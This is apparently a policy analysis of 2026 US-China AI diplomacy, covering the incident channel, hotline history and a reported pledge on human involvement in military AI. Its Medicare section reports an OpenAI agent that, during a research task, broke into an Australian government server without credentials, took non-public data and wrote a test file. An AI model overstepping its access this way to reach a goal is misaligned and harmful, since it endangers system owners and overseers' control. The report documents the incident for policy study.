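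The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passage on AI. The Chinese passage is the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese government list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
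| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agree "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
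| Name of the technology | The presidents agreed on "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" and mentions no agreement on a name |

Apart from the names, the texts are almost identical, so the two teams must have worked from a shared draft. This is an advance on May, when the White House's fact sheet on the Beijing summit omitted AI and the Chinese confirmation reported by Xinhua gave no agenda or date. The shared wording also makes the remaining differences more interesting, since the negotiators had probably noticed them.

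The two dates differ slightly. The American wording, "by November", would allow a meeting in October, which the Treasury had mentioned as possible in an answer to Reuters. Sputnik's Chinese version of the American text puts the exchange before November. The Chinese list commits both sides to November itself, when Xi would host Trump in Shenzhen. The Korea Times interpreted the American text as referring to the same occasion.

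The difference between "established" and "agree on the establishment" matters less, because both governments seem to have counted the New York talks as the first exchange. Both wrote of the "next" exchange, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) calls it the next "round".

The stated purpose is modest, since officials can exchange views without agreeing on anything or changing what they do. On Thursday morning, Xi had spoken of exchanging views on risks and benefits in nearly the words that both governments published, which suggests that the teams had settled much of the text before the presidents met. Putting "benefits" beside "risks" would have suited both presidents, because Chinese officials had been pairing safety with development all summer and Trump disliked talk of AI as a threat.

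The proposal for the incident channel also changed between New York and Washington. Bessent had spoken of a mechanism for notification, but in Washington it became a channel for communication. Notification suggests that a government is expected to report certain events, while a communication channel lets it report them if it chooses. The Washington version also dropped the reference to national security, so the channel could cover more kinds of incident, but there is less guidance on which ones matter. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that neither the White House nor the Chinese government defined an incident.

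It isn't clear who wanted the looser wording. Chinese negotiators may have resisted anything that sounded like a duty to report. But the Americans also had a reason to prefer the looser wording, because the administration could not promise to report what American companies had not told it.

Both passages leave out most of what the two sides had reportedly wanted to discuss. Neither mentions AI-directed cyberattacks, self-policing by companies, distillation, or keeping powerful models from non-state actors, all of which the Americans had raised in public or through unnamed sources. They also don't mention Mythos, the release of future frontier models, or restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which analysts had named as China's priorities. They omit the misuse of AI and human control over it, although Xi had spoken about both on the Thursday and, according to Sputnik, Trump had not objected.

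### "Super intelligence"

The texts differ most clearly in what they call the technology. Trump had been promoting the term "super intelligence" for some weeks and had used it in his speech to the United Nations that month. The Korea Times reports that he prefers it because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". According to the White House, he signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

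In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people at almost everything. Amodei and the other executives who called for a slowdown used the word in roughly this sense. The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI as a whole, including systems nowhere near that level. Readers who don't know this could think the SI Dialogue is about something much more distant and dramatic than it is.

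The White House said that both presidents had agreed to the term, but the evidence that Xi did so comes only from the American side. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and records no agreement on terminology, although it mentions the two countries' alliance in the Second World War. Beijing does not contradict Trump in these documents either. Perhaps Xi did not object to Americans using the term, and Trump took this for agreement. This would have been an easy courtesy for Beijing, as long as nobody expected Chinese officials to use the term themselves.

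Having two names for the talks is a minor inconvenience for diplomats, but the difference could matter more for the incident channel, because neither government has published a definition. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that an ordinary AI agent is not a "super intelligence". This argument is weak, because the administration itself uses the term broadly, but a government trying to avoid embarrassment might use it anyway. "AI incident", by contrast, is so broad that it could include a crash by a driverless taxi.

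### What kind of commitment this is

The agreement is political and not legally binding, so either government could stop taking part without breaking a treaty. Each government published its own summary, and neither gives a budget, staff or lead agency for the work on AI. The only date given for that work is for the dialogue, so the incident channel has no deadline.

The same documents are more specific about trade. The White House announced that China planned to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. The tariff arrangement covers $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the Board of Trade already had a working group on access to agricultural markets. In the Chinese list, the presidents "give instructions" that the trade outcomes "be implemented", a phrase missing from the item on AI. The trade promises are not necessarily binding either, and coal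 imports are easier to quantify than talks, but anyone can check in 2028 whether the coal arrived.

A closer comparison is the memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, which the two countries' armed forces intend to sign "as soon as possible", according to the Chinese list. That plan is also vague, but it at least provides for a written document. Military officers would probably be among the first to need information if an AI accident looked like an attack, but neither published AI passage connects the new channel to the military one.

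The documents also do not specify who will run the dialogue. On 24 September the commerce ministry placed it under the trade consultation mechanism. Two days later the Chinese list included AI as a separate item, two places below trade. This may only have been for neatness, or Beijing may have wanted to be free to assign AI to other officials later.

If the trade teams keep responsibility for the AI consultations, they will have to negotiate over technology restrictions at the same time. The short extension of the truce pushed those restrictions into the next round of trade talks, along with tariffs and rare earths, according to *Five key takeaways*. Greer had said in New York that chip controls were not part of the AI consultations. Keeping the two apart will be harder when the same people have to deal with both before the truce runs out, presumably in January.

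Stan quotes Kratsios as writing soon afterwards that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that the US rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Nothing in the two texts resembles such a scheme. Kratsios may have been reassuring conservatives at home, or responding to China's long-standing wish for the United Nations to play a central part in governing AI. His remarks do not rule out an agreement between the two countries alone, but they suggest that the administration would be reluctant to turn an exchange of views into common rules for developers.

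Still, a political commitment has some force when presidents make it in public. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Shenzhen in November and at the G20 summit in Florida in December. If officials failed to hold the November exchange, people would notice within weeks. The incident channel has no deadline, so a delay there would be harder to notice.

### How observers judged the outcome

Many news reports treated the summit as successful in tone but short on substance. AFP's report, carried in *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, described the visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". ABC News and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both drawing on the Associated Press, found no major breakthroughs but cited analysts who thought new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

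Others thought AI was the exception. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reports that analysts considered the new AI channel possibly the most consequential result of the visit, and more important in the long term than the extended truce. Mattering more than the truce is fairly easy, since the extension lasts two months. But the analysts have a fair point about novelty, since the two governments had never before agreed on a channel for AI incidents, while most of the trade items continued or adjusted earlier arrangements.

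Before the summit, George Chen of The Asia Group told Sedensky that the notification mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow", and that the agreement to continue the dialogue was significant. His claim about the dialogue has held up better. The Geneva talks ended without a date for another meeting, while this time both governments published one. The notification mechanism was still an American proposal when Chen spoke, and other countries cannot copy much from it because nobody has described its procedures.

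Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized". He was speaking about the visit as a whole, and his comment fits the military memorandum and the Board of Trade at least as well as the AI channel, which did not yet have an institution to support it.

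Some reports compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) mentions the comparison but adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Trump had said that beating China was the main thing that mattered in AI, and Berkowitz saw the agreement as Trump's acknowledgement that China was a serious competitor. Beijing would have welcomed the acknowledgement, though it does little for safety by itself.

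Berkowitz's doubts are the most useful of these assessments because they concern what the governments would do after an accident. The sceptics who complained of too few breakthroughs were mostly judging the visit by its trade results. The AI agreement was a better diplomatic first step than Geneva, since a second meeting was scheduled and both governments had evidently negotiated the text, but it had barely begun as a safety measure. ABC News and CBS News called it an "AI safety channel" in their headlines, but neither government's published passage on AI contains the word "safety".

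## How the incident channel could work, and where it could fail

By mid-November the two governments had published almost nothing about how the incident channel would operate. Bessent had said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its own models, but "promptly" could mean within an hour or a week. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), he gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert. Neither government had defined a serious incident, named the officials who would send and receive alerts, or said what a government must do when it gets one. Neither had given companies a role, although a company will often be the first to know that something has gone wrong.

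Bessent's wording also leaves a gap. Suppose a criminal in California uses a downloaded copy of DeepSeek to attack a Chinese hospital. By Bessent's description, Beijing would be responsible for sending the warning because the model is Chinese, but American police are more likely to find the criminal.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, prefers to treat the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lets rivals see more of what each other is doing and makes accidental escalation less likely. The arrangement isn't arms control, because it has no means of enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's AI development. This suggests a modest standard for success, which the channel meets if a warning arrives in time and its recipients find it believable enough to wait before acting.

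The channel is also easier to defend in Washington because it is modest. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the American free-market think tank R Street, opposes any enforceable limit on AI but supports crisis channels because they would not constrain American developers.

### From detection to response

Someone first has to detect the incident. When an AI agent breaks into a system, it leaves traces in the developer's and the victim's records, but both may go unread for weeks. Each government decides how much its own companies must log and review. Talks could still help a little. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body in which the two governments would regularly share information about incidents and their own AI rules, so that each would at least know what the other's companies are supposed to watch for.

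The company then has to tell its government, so someone must decide whether reporting is mandatory and which agency should receive the report. Choosing the agency is difficult. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry has made AI a formal responsibility of its arms control department, while in Washington the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for it. The officials who negotiated the channel came from the trade talks and belong to none of these offices. A company could easily report to an agency that has no access to the channel.

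Next, the government has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for this, EconoTimes reports. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two countries should agree on how to classify incidents, and Godek and Elmgren also want shared definitions. Officials will stop reading the alerts if the threshold is too low, and they may never send one if it is too high.

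A case from spring 2026 shows how hard it is to draw the line. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. CNN broke the story on 18 September, the day before the New York talks opened. Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the case deserved far more attention than speculation about rogue AI.

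The Pentagon nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. This would count as an incident under a definition based on the risk of a military clash, but not under one written with runaway agents in mind, because no agent had escaped and nobody had broken into a Chinese computer. Judged by the risk of a clash, it was more serious than any of the break-ins that AI companies disclosed that summer. But it is hard to imagine the Pentagon volunteering to tell Beijing about it.

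Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a US–China military hotline for AI incidents in *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), a pair of essays published by Brookings. As Baptista and Chen describe the proposal, a government could use the hotline to say that its AI had acted by mistake or without permission, or that officials were still investigating. The last option is the most useful because the sender seldom knows what happened in the first hours of an incident, and a form that allowed only "ours" or "not ours" would push officials to guess.

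Sun also wants designated contact points and emergency communication procedures, so that officials know whom to contact in a crisis and how. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. That would favour using the channel often for small matters, because officials who have exchanged routine messages with a counterpart have some basis for judging an urgent one.

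The receiver can check part of a warning on its own by searching its records for the traces the sender describes or testing whether a reported flaw exists. It cannot check whether someone in the other government ordered the intrusion. Godek and Elmgren propose that the two sides review incidents together afterwards. These reviews would come too late to help in the crisis, but they would gradually show whether each side's warnings had been accurate.

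The last step is the response, which LaRoche thinks the two countries have neglected as much as the criteria. Without a common understanding of what to do after an alert, he argues, a government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Jiang describes how this might happen with no human involved. One country's defensive AI reacts automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country reads the reaction as an attack and retaliates before anyone knows what started it. Messages between officials would be too slow to prevent this. The channel would therefore work better alongside a rule like the one Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes in the companion essay, under which only humans could start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings proposals.

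### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data system of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident, so outsiders can follow the warning almost hour by hour, which is rare for AI incidents. The account below mostly follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and uses Australian time.

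The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. Early on 19 June it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by Services Australia, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent took public and non-public data, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

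OpenAI did not notice the intrusion at the time. After the Hugging Face breach, it reviewed what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and discovered it. Its security team had written up the case by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), relaying reports in the *Guardian*, adds that the email was five paragraphs long.

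Staff checked that inbox once a day. They saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September, began testing the claim after the weekend, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September with help from the agency's penetration testers, who probe its systems for weaknesses. Services Australia told the country's signals intelligence agency the same day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear until nine days after the email, around when the New York talks opened. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia first asked OpenAI for more details on 22 September.

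OpenAI had an earlier chance to tell the Australian government about its breach of a health department website. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned it. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings.

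The delay had three parts, and a channel between governments would have dealt with only one of them directly.

| Stage | Dates | Length | Could a government channel have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not noticed the intrusion | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | No |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | Only if OpenAI had told the US government |
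| The warning was at Services Australia but had not reached the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Yes |

### If the portal had been Chinese

If the agent had instead entered a statistics portal run by China's health insurance administration, and the incident channel had already existed, the clearest gain would have been in the last nine days. A message from a known American official to a known Chinese one would not have waited a day and a half in a tips inbox, and senior people in Beijing could have heard about the incident the same day.

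The message would also have supplied the most important facts, that the intruder was an OpenAI agent and that nobody had sent it. A Chinese investigator with only the traces to go on would have seen an intruder coming from American machines, reading a government server's settings and testing whether it could write files, which looks much like the work of a spy preparing to come back.

Suppose a Chinese analyst had spotted the intrusion on 20 June and Beijing had used the channel to ask about it. US officials would have checked with their own agencies and perhaps with the AI companies. OpenAI did not yet know, so Washington could honestly have answered that the intruder was not American. When the truth came out in August or September, that answer would have looked like a lie and damaged the channel more than silence. This is another reason to let governments reply that they are still investigating,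 and to treat a quick denial with suspicion, because even a sincere one may be wrong.

It is also doubtful whether Washington would have reported the breach. The data were health statistics, and the agent apparently took nothing about individual patients. Sedensky reported that Bessent's original proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security, and an American official could reasonably have decided that this one did not. Beijing would probably have disagreed. Albanese's reaction suggests that a break-in looks more serious to the government whose server it is, but the other government decides whether to notify.

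The warning itself would have been delicate because, to be useful, it had to describe a working way into a government server. From the day OpenAI told Washington, American officials would have known about an unrepaired hole in a Chinese state system, and US intelligence agencies might have wanted to keep it open. Even if they had left it alone, Chinese officials would have wondered what had happened in the meantime. Australia, a close intelligence partner of the US, had much less reason to worry. With China, each day between the company's report and the alert would make the warning less credible.

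Politics could also complicate an alert. One sent on 10 September would have reached Beijing two days after three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, and two weeks before Xi's visit. American officials would have been tempted to wait until after the visit, but they might not have been able to, because a company can publish whenever it likes. The documents show that Australian staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready. A Chinese official who had kept an alert confidential would be even angrier to read about it in the news.

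The channel would not have changed how long OpenAI took to look at its own records. It could have shortened the 29 days that followed only if OpenAI had been required, or at least strongly pressed, to tell the US government. Most of the value of an alert to Beijing therefore depends on American domestic rules, and the value of an alert to Washington depends just as much on Chinese ones.

### Earlier hotlines

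The usual model for a hotline between rivals is the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Urgent messages had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis the previous October. According to *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), the Soviet ambassador in Washington had to give his messages to a telegraph runner and hope that the man went straight to the office. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) traces the hotline agreement to an American working paper of December 1962 on the danger of war through accident, miscalculation or failed communication.

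The hotline carried text, which gave leaders time to read and think. They used it during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, among other crises. Freeman and McFarland (2026) write in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that it was used dozens of times, and they quote a US defence secretary who in 1983 called it "invaluable in major crises". Ruhl is more cautious, noting that most such messages are secret and that nobody can know what would have happened without the hotline.

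In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union committed to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents that could create a risk of nuclear war, and to give warning of some missile launches. Ruhl proposes an AI version that would also require notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. Those added requirements go well beyond what Trump and Xi agreed to, since a training run is a trade secret rather than an accident.

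The comparison with AI is imperfect because in 1971 only governments had nuclear weapons, so the government that had to give the warning also had the information. A US president can learn about a lost warhead from his own armed forces, but he depends on a company such as OpenAI to notice a runaway agent and tell him about it.

The US and China have had crisis lines for almost 30 years. They set up a link between the presidents in 1998, a defence telephone link in 2008, and a cybercrime hotline in 2016. The cybercrime hotline is the closest forerunner of the AI channel. Freeman and McFarland's history of American attempts to reach Beijing in a crisis, over these lines and by other means, is discouraging.

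| Year | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | Jiang Zemin refuses Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledges US radio messages, then ignores them |
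| 2020 | Chinese commanders fear a US attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley reassures his counterpart by phone |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | The US defence secretary and General Milley cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The US shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refuses the US defence secretary's call |

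Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for the silence. Chinese leaders suspect that hotlines make the US bolder, as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. Some Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which they would lose by calming things down over the phone. Junior officials have no authority to speak to Americans and could face accusations of foreign influence if they did, so nobody answers until the top leadership has settled on a position, which may take days.

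In 2020, the case that went well, Beijing feared an attack and Milley called to say that none was coming. In 1999, 2022 and 2023, Beijing was angry about something the US had done openly, and talking to Americans would have looked weak. A warning about a runaway AI agent would partly resemble both situations. It would reassure Beijing that an intrusion was not an attack, but it would also be an admission that an American company had done some damage.

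This record gives little reason to expect that Beijing will answer a call. It may not have to, because a notification serves its main purpose once the right people have read it, even if they don't reply. Freeman and McFarland, drawing on another of Ruhl's proposals, recommend a text line that lets the receiver confirm that a message has arrived without sending a formal reply. A junior Chinese official could do that without speaking for the government, and Washington would at least know that the message had arrived.

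Written messages help less when the information has to come from China. American investigators who find an intruder may need to know whether it came from a Chinese company, and American utilities may need to be warned about a Chinese AI agent that is out of control. Both would have to wait for approval at the top in Beijing, so the channel will probably carry warnings to China faster than it carries them to the United States.

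### Whether shared vulnerability is enough

Sun argues that the channel needs only shared vulnerability, not trust, and this explains well why a government would send a warning. If an American agent got loose in a Chinese power network, Washington would want Beijing to know it was an accident, for America's own safety.

It explains less well why the other government would believe the warning. A state caught hacking could blame a runaway agent, and no technical test would settle whether it was lying. It could also send a false alert to see how its rival reacts. Repeated use would discourage this somewhat, because a government caught sending one false alert would be less likely to be believed when it sent a true one. But a government might think a single large deception worth the lost credibility.

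A quick warning can partly substitute for trust. Hackers who want to stay hidden don't warn their victims, so a warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is fairly good evidence of an accident, while the same message sent after the victim has complained looks like an excuse. OpenAI's email apparently reached Services Australia before the agency had noticed anything, but the agency could have noticed at any point in the nearly three months before the email was sent.

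Sending an alert could expose weaknesses, but that risk is manageable. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests that cooperation might start with small exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. The first message in an alert could likewise give only the time, the target and the sender's view that the event was an accident. Details of the flaw could go directly to the people repairing it. A spy could still use those details, but the owner of the broken system needs them, and withholding them would leave the system vulnerable to everyone else.

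The lack of a role for companies is a more serious problem. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore considers the channel easily achievable as a confidence-building measure, but he told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key missing element. In the Medicare case, the prime minister's office heard nothing for 92 days, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI sent its email. Godek and Elmgren would give industry representatives seats in the subgroups of their standing body, beside technical and cybersecurity officials. That would help the two sides write sensible definitions, but it would not make companies report their own failures. Either government could require such reports by law without waiting for the other.

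Harjani also doubts whether the two sides will use the channel effectively, with good reason. China has often suspended military contacts with the United States after a crisis and later negotiated new ones, so an agreement to set up a channel is little evidence that it will stay open. Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful. They point to the regular talks on military safety at sea that the two countries began in 1998, and argue that such arrangements last when meetings are routine, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

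Freeman and McFarland prefer several quiet channels to one prominent one that Beijing can close to make a point. They suggest low-profile meetings between designated officials and a nonpartisan American coordinator who would stay on when the administration changes. They also credit unofficial contacts with part of the success in 2020, because private experts told the Pentagon about China's fears before Milley called. The unofficial AI dialogues could similarly pass on concerns about an incident that neither government wants to mention first.

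## The Shenzhen summit and the November round of talks

On 10 November, Bessent addressed a New York dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit group that promotes contact between the two countries. He still spoke of the incident channel in the future tense, more than six weeks after Trump and Xi had approved it. The Treasury released his prepared text the same day. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), the speech was mostly about the economy, and his main message was that the US wanted to depend less on China without cutting ties.

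Bessent said the US had begun the AI dialogue at Trump's direction, to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as Reuters reports in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He also said they had agreed to set up the incident channel.

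Neither government's September text on AI had covered testing or human control, so Bessent was adding both to the agenda. He did not say which tests he had in mind. The American process for measuring how well a model can hack is classified, so an exchange would probably have to start with something less sensitive. On human control, he proposed only that the two sides compare practices, which was much less than the agreement he announced ten days later.

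He also warned that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences between the United States and China", whose interests and methods would not always match. This was fairly safe to say before a summit. It discouraged high hopes in an audience that favours engagement and gave critics in Washington less reason to call him naive.

At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for more cooperation on trade, technology and culture, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). The Chinese-language report does not quote him on AI. It says the US intended to make "super intelligence" a focus of its consultations with China in Shenzhen.

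The officials who had met in New York in September seemed busier with trade than with AI. Greer and He Lifeng held a video call the week before the dinner. Sedensky (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*, reports that Greer pressed China to keep its promises on farm purchases and rare earths, while China complained about American trade restrictions. Sedensky's brief account does not mention AI.

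### The presidents' meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They were friendly in public. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

The US had also caused new friction over technology by tightening its chip controls three days earlier.

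*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces Xinhua's readout, in which Xi addresses AI in one sentence, after trade, drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud. Xi said the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that the technology "always remains under human control". He had used almost the same words about human control in Shanghai in July, so this was an established Chinese position.

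In Xinhua's readout, Trump calls for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Xinhua used Trump's preferred term in his remarks but "artificial intelligence" in Xi's, so Beijing had still not adopted the American name.

Trump also spoke about AI at the APEC leaders' meeting that day. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, but accepted that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes contrasts this with Xi's position, and the two did differ, since Xi had called in July for shared international rules and technical standards. But in Xinhua's account of their meeting, Xi asked Trump only for coordination between the two countries, which is compatible with rejecting global rules.

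### Where "minimum guardrails" came from

Some headlines said that the presidents had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase comes from Trump's interview with NBC on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence, were both strongly interested in it, and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails. Trump added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The article's quotations seem to have been translated back into English, so his exact words may have differed slightly.

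Even on this account, the headlines overstate what happened, because the two leaders think some guardrails would be good but have not agreed on any. Xinhua's readout does not use the word "guardrails", and EconoTimes notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on. Trump had been just as vague after the Beijing summit in May, when he spoke of "standard guardrails".

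### The reported agreement on military AI

On 20 November, back from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC about a more specific result. In the Reuters report published by AsiaOne, he called it one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, and he described it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
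- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are three different rules. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing a route or a computer sorting supplies. "Major military actions" leaves out most of what armed forces do each day. The last version is narrower still, since it covers only the launch of an operation. A general could order an attack and then let software choose every target, and a human would still have been involved in launching it.

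Bessent probably did not mean "any" literally. Warships already carry short-range defences that can fire on incoming missiles automatically, because people react too slowly, and neither navy is likely to give them up. Reuters also says the agreement requires "other safeguards", without naming them.

Xinhua's readout does not confirm any of this. The closest it comes is Xi's general remark that AI must remain under human control, and it does not mention weapons or armed forces. Beijing may have confirmed the agreement later in a statement that got little attention abroad, but no such statement is known.

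The difference has two plausible explanations. The presidents may have discussed military AI specifically, and Chinese officials may have left it out of the readout because they did not want a commitment in writing. Alternatively, Xi may have said that AI must stay under human control, Trump may have agreed, and Bessent may have described this as an agreement about military decisions. Trump had similarly announced in September that Xi had accepted the name "super intelligence", but no Chinese document recorded this.

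Bessent's statements about the AI talks in May and September were more definite than what the two governments then confirmed, though both had some basis in fact. The same is probably true of his account of the military agreement. If so, Trump and Xi did express a common view, but Bessent's wording is more precise than anything they settled.

The length of the meeting also suggests this. American and Chinese diplomats needed more than a year to negotiate the one sentence about nuclear weapons agreed in 2024. In Shenzhen the presidents had about an hour for everything, including Taiwan, trade and Iran. Officials could have worked out the military language beforehand, as they evidently did with the AI passage in September, but then both governments would probably have published it.

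### Compared with the nuclear statement of 2024

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | The use of nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" or only "major" actions, depending on the sentence |
| Role of people | They keep "control" | They are "involved" |
| American source | A written White House readout | Bessent's television interview |
| Chinese source | An official summary with the same point | A readout on human control of AI in general |
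| Means of checking | None | None known |

The new agreement is much wider than the nuclear principle. Conventional strikes are far more common than decisions about nuclear weapons, and armed forces have more reason to automate them. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had recommended extending the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons, a smaller step than the one Bessent described. Hardly anyone wants to let a machine start a nuclear war, but if both governments really accepted even the narrowest version Bessent gave, they would have addressed a use of AI that either might want.

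But it is also weaker in almost every other way. A person who controls a decision can refuse, and that refusal is final, whereas a person can be "involved" in a decision with very little influence over it. If an AI system picks 200 targets and an officer has ten minutes to approve the list, the rule is satisfied even though the officer has only three seconds for each target and no practical way to find a mistake.

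At least four arrangements could count as involvement:

- An officer examines and approves each strike.
- An officer watches the system at work and can stop it.
- A commander approves the operation, and the system then chooses its own targets.
- Officers set the rules in advance, and the system acts when the conditions are met.

Only the first two give someone a chance to catch an error in a particular strike, and the second works only if the system is slow enough for a person to follow. The last would make the agreement almost meaningless, since people write the rules for every automatic weapon. Bessent's statement that AI should not be "autonomous" for major actions seems to exclude the last, but his statement about launching an operation would allow the third.

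Even close human involvement would not prevent every accident. In the spring of 2026, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a language model's false report, even though people were involved at every step. The danger arose because people trusted the report, and a rule about who launches an operation does not address that problem.

How the rule applies to cyberattacks is also unclear. Bessent did not say whether shutting down a power grid by computer is a military action. He also did not say whether the rule covers automatic responses to an intrusion, or intelligence agencies, which carry out many cyber operations.

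Bessent argued that the rivalry over AI would not affect the agreement. He is right that the two countries can compete to build better models and still keep people in charge of their weapons, but the competition makes that harder. If one side's weapons can act in seconds, a commander on the other side who waits for a person's approval may lose. Each military may also suspect the other of not waiting, and neither could easily check.

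The agreement may still be worth having. Officials on both sides can cite it when they argue for keeping people in the chain of command, and the two countries' armed forces could reasonably use it to start discussing what "major" and "involved" mean. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agreement as settled in its title, but its summary adds that neither side had explained how it would work as of 28 November, nine days after the summit.

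Trump and Xi also met President Vladimir Putin of Russia in Shenzhen. EconoTimes reports that the three pledged a dialogue on nuclear risk but made no new arms-control agreement. The dialogue would be a natural place to discuss AI in nuclear command systems, though Russia's earlier opposition to language on human control is a reason to doubt that this will happen.

### Whether the November round took place

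In September, both governments promised to hold another exchange in their AI dialogue by the end of November. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the talks as due. There is no known public record of a separate AI meeting after that.

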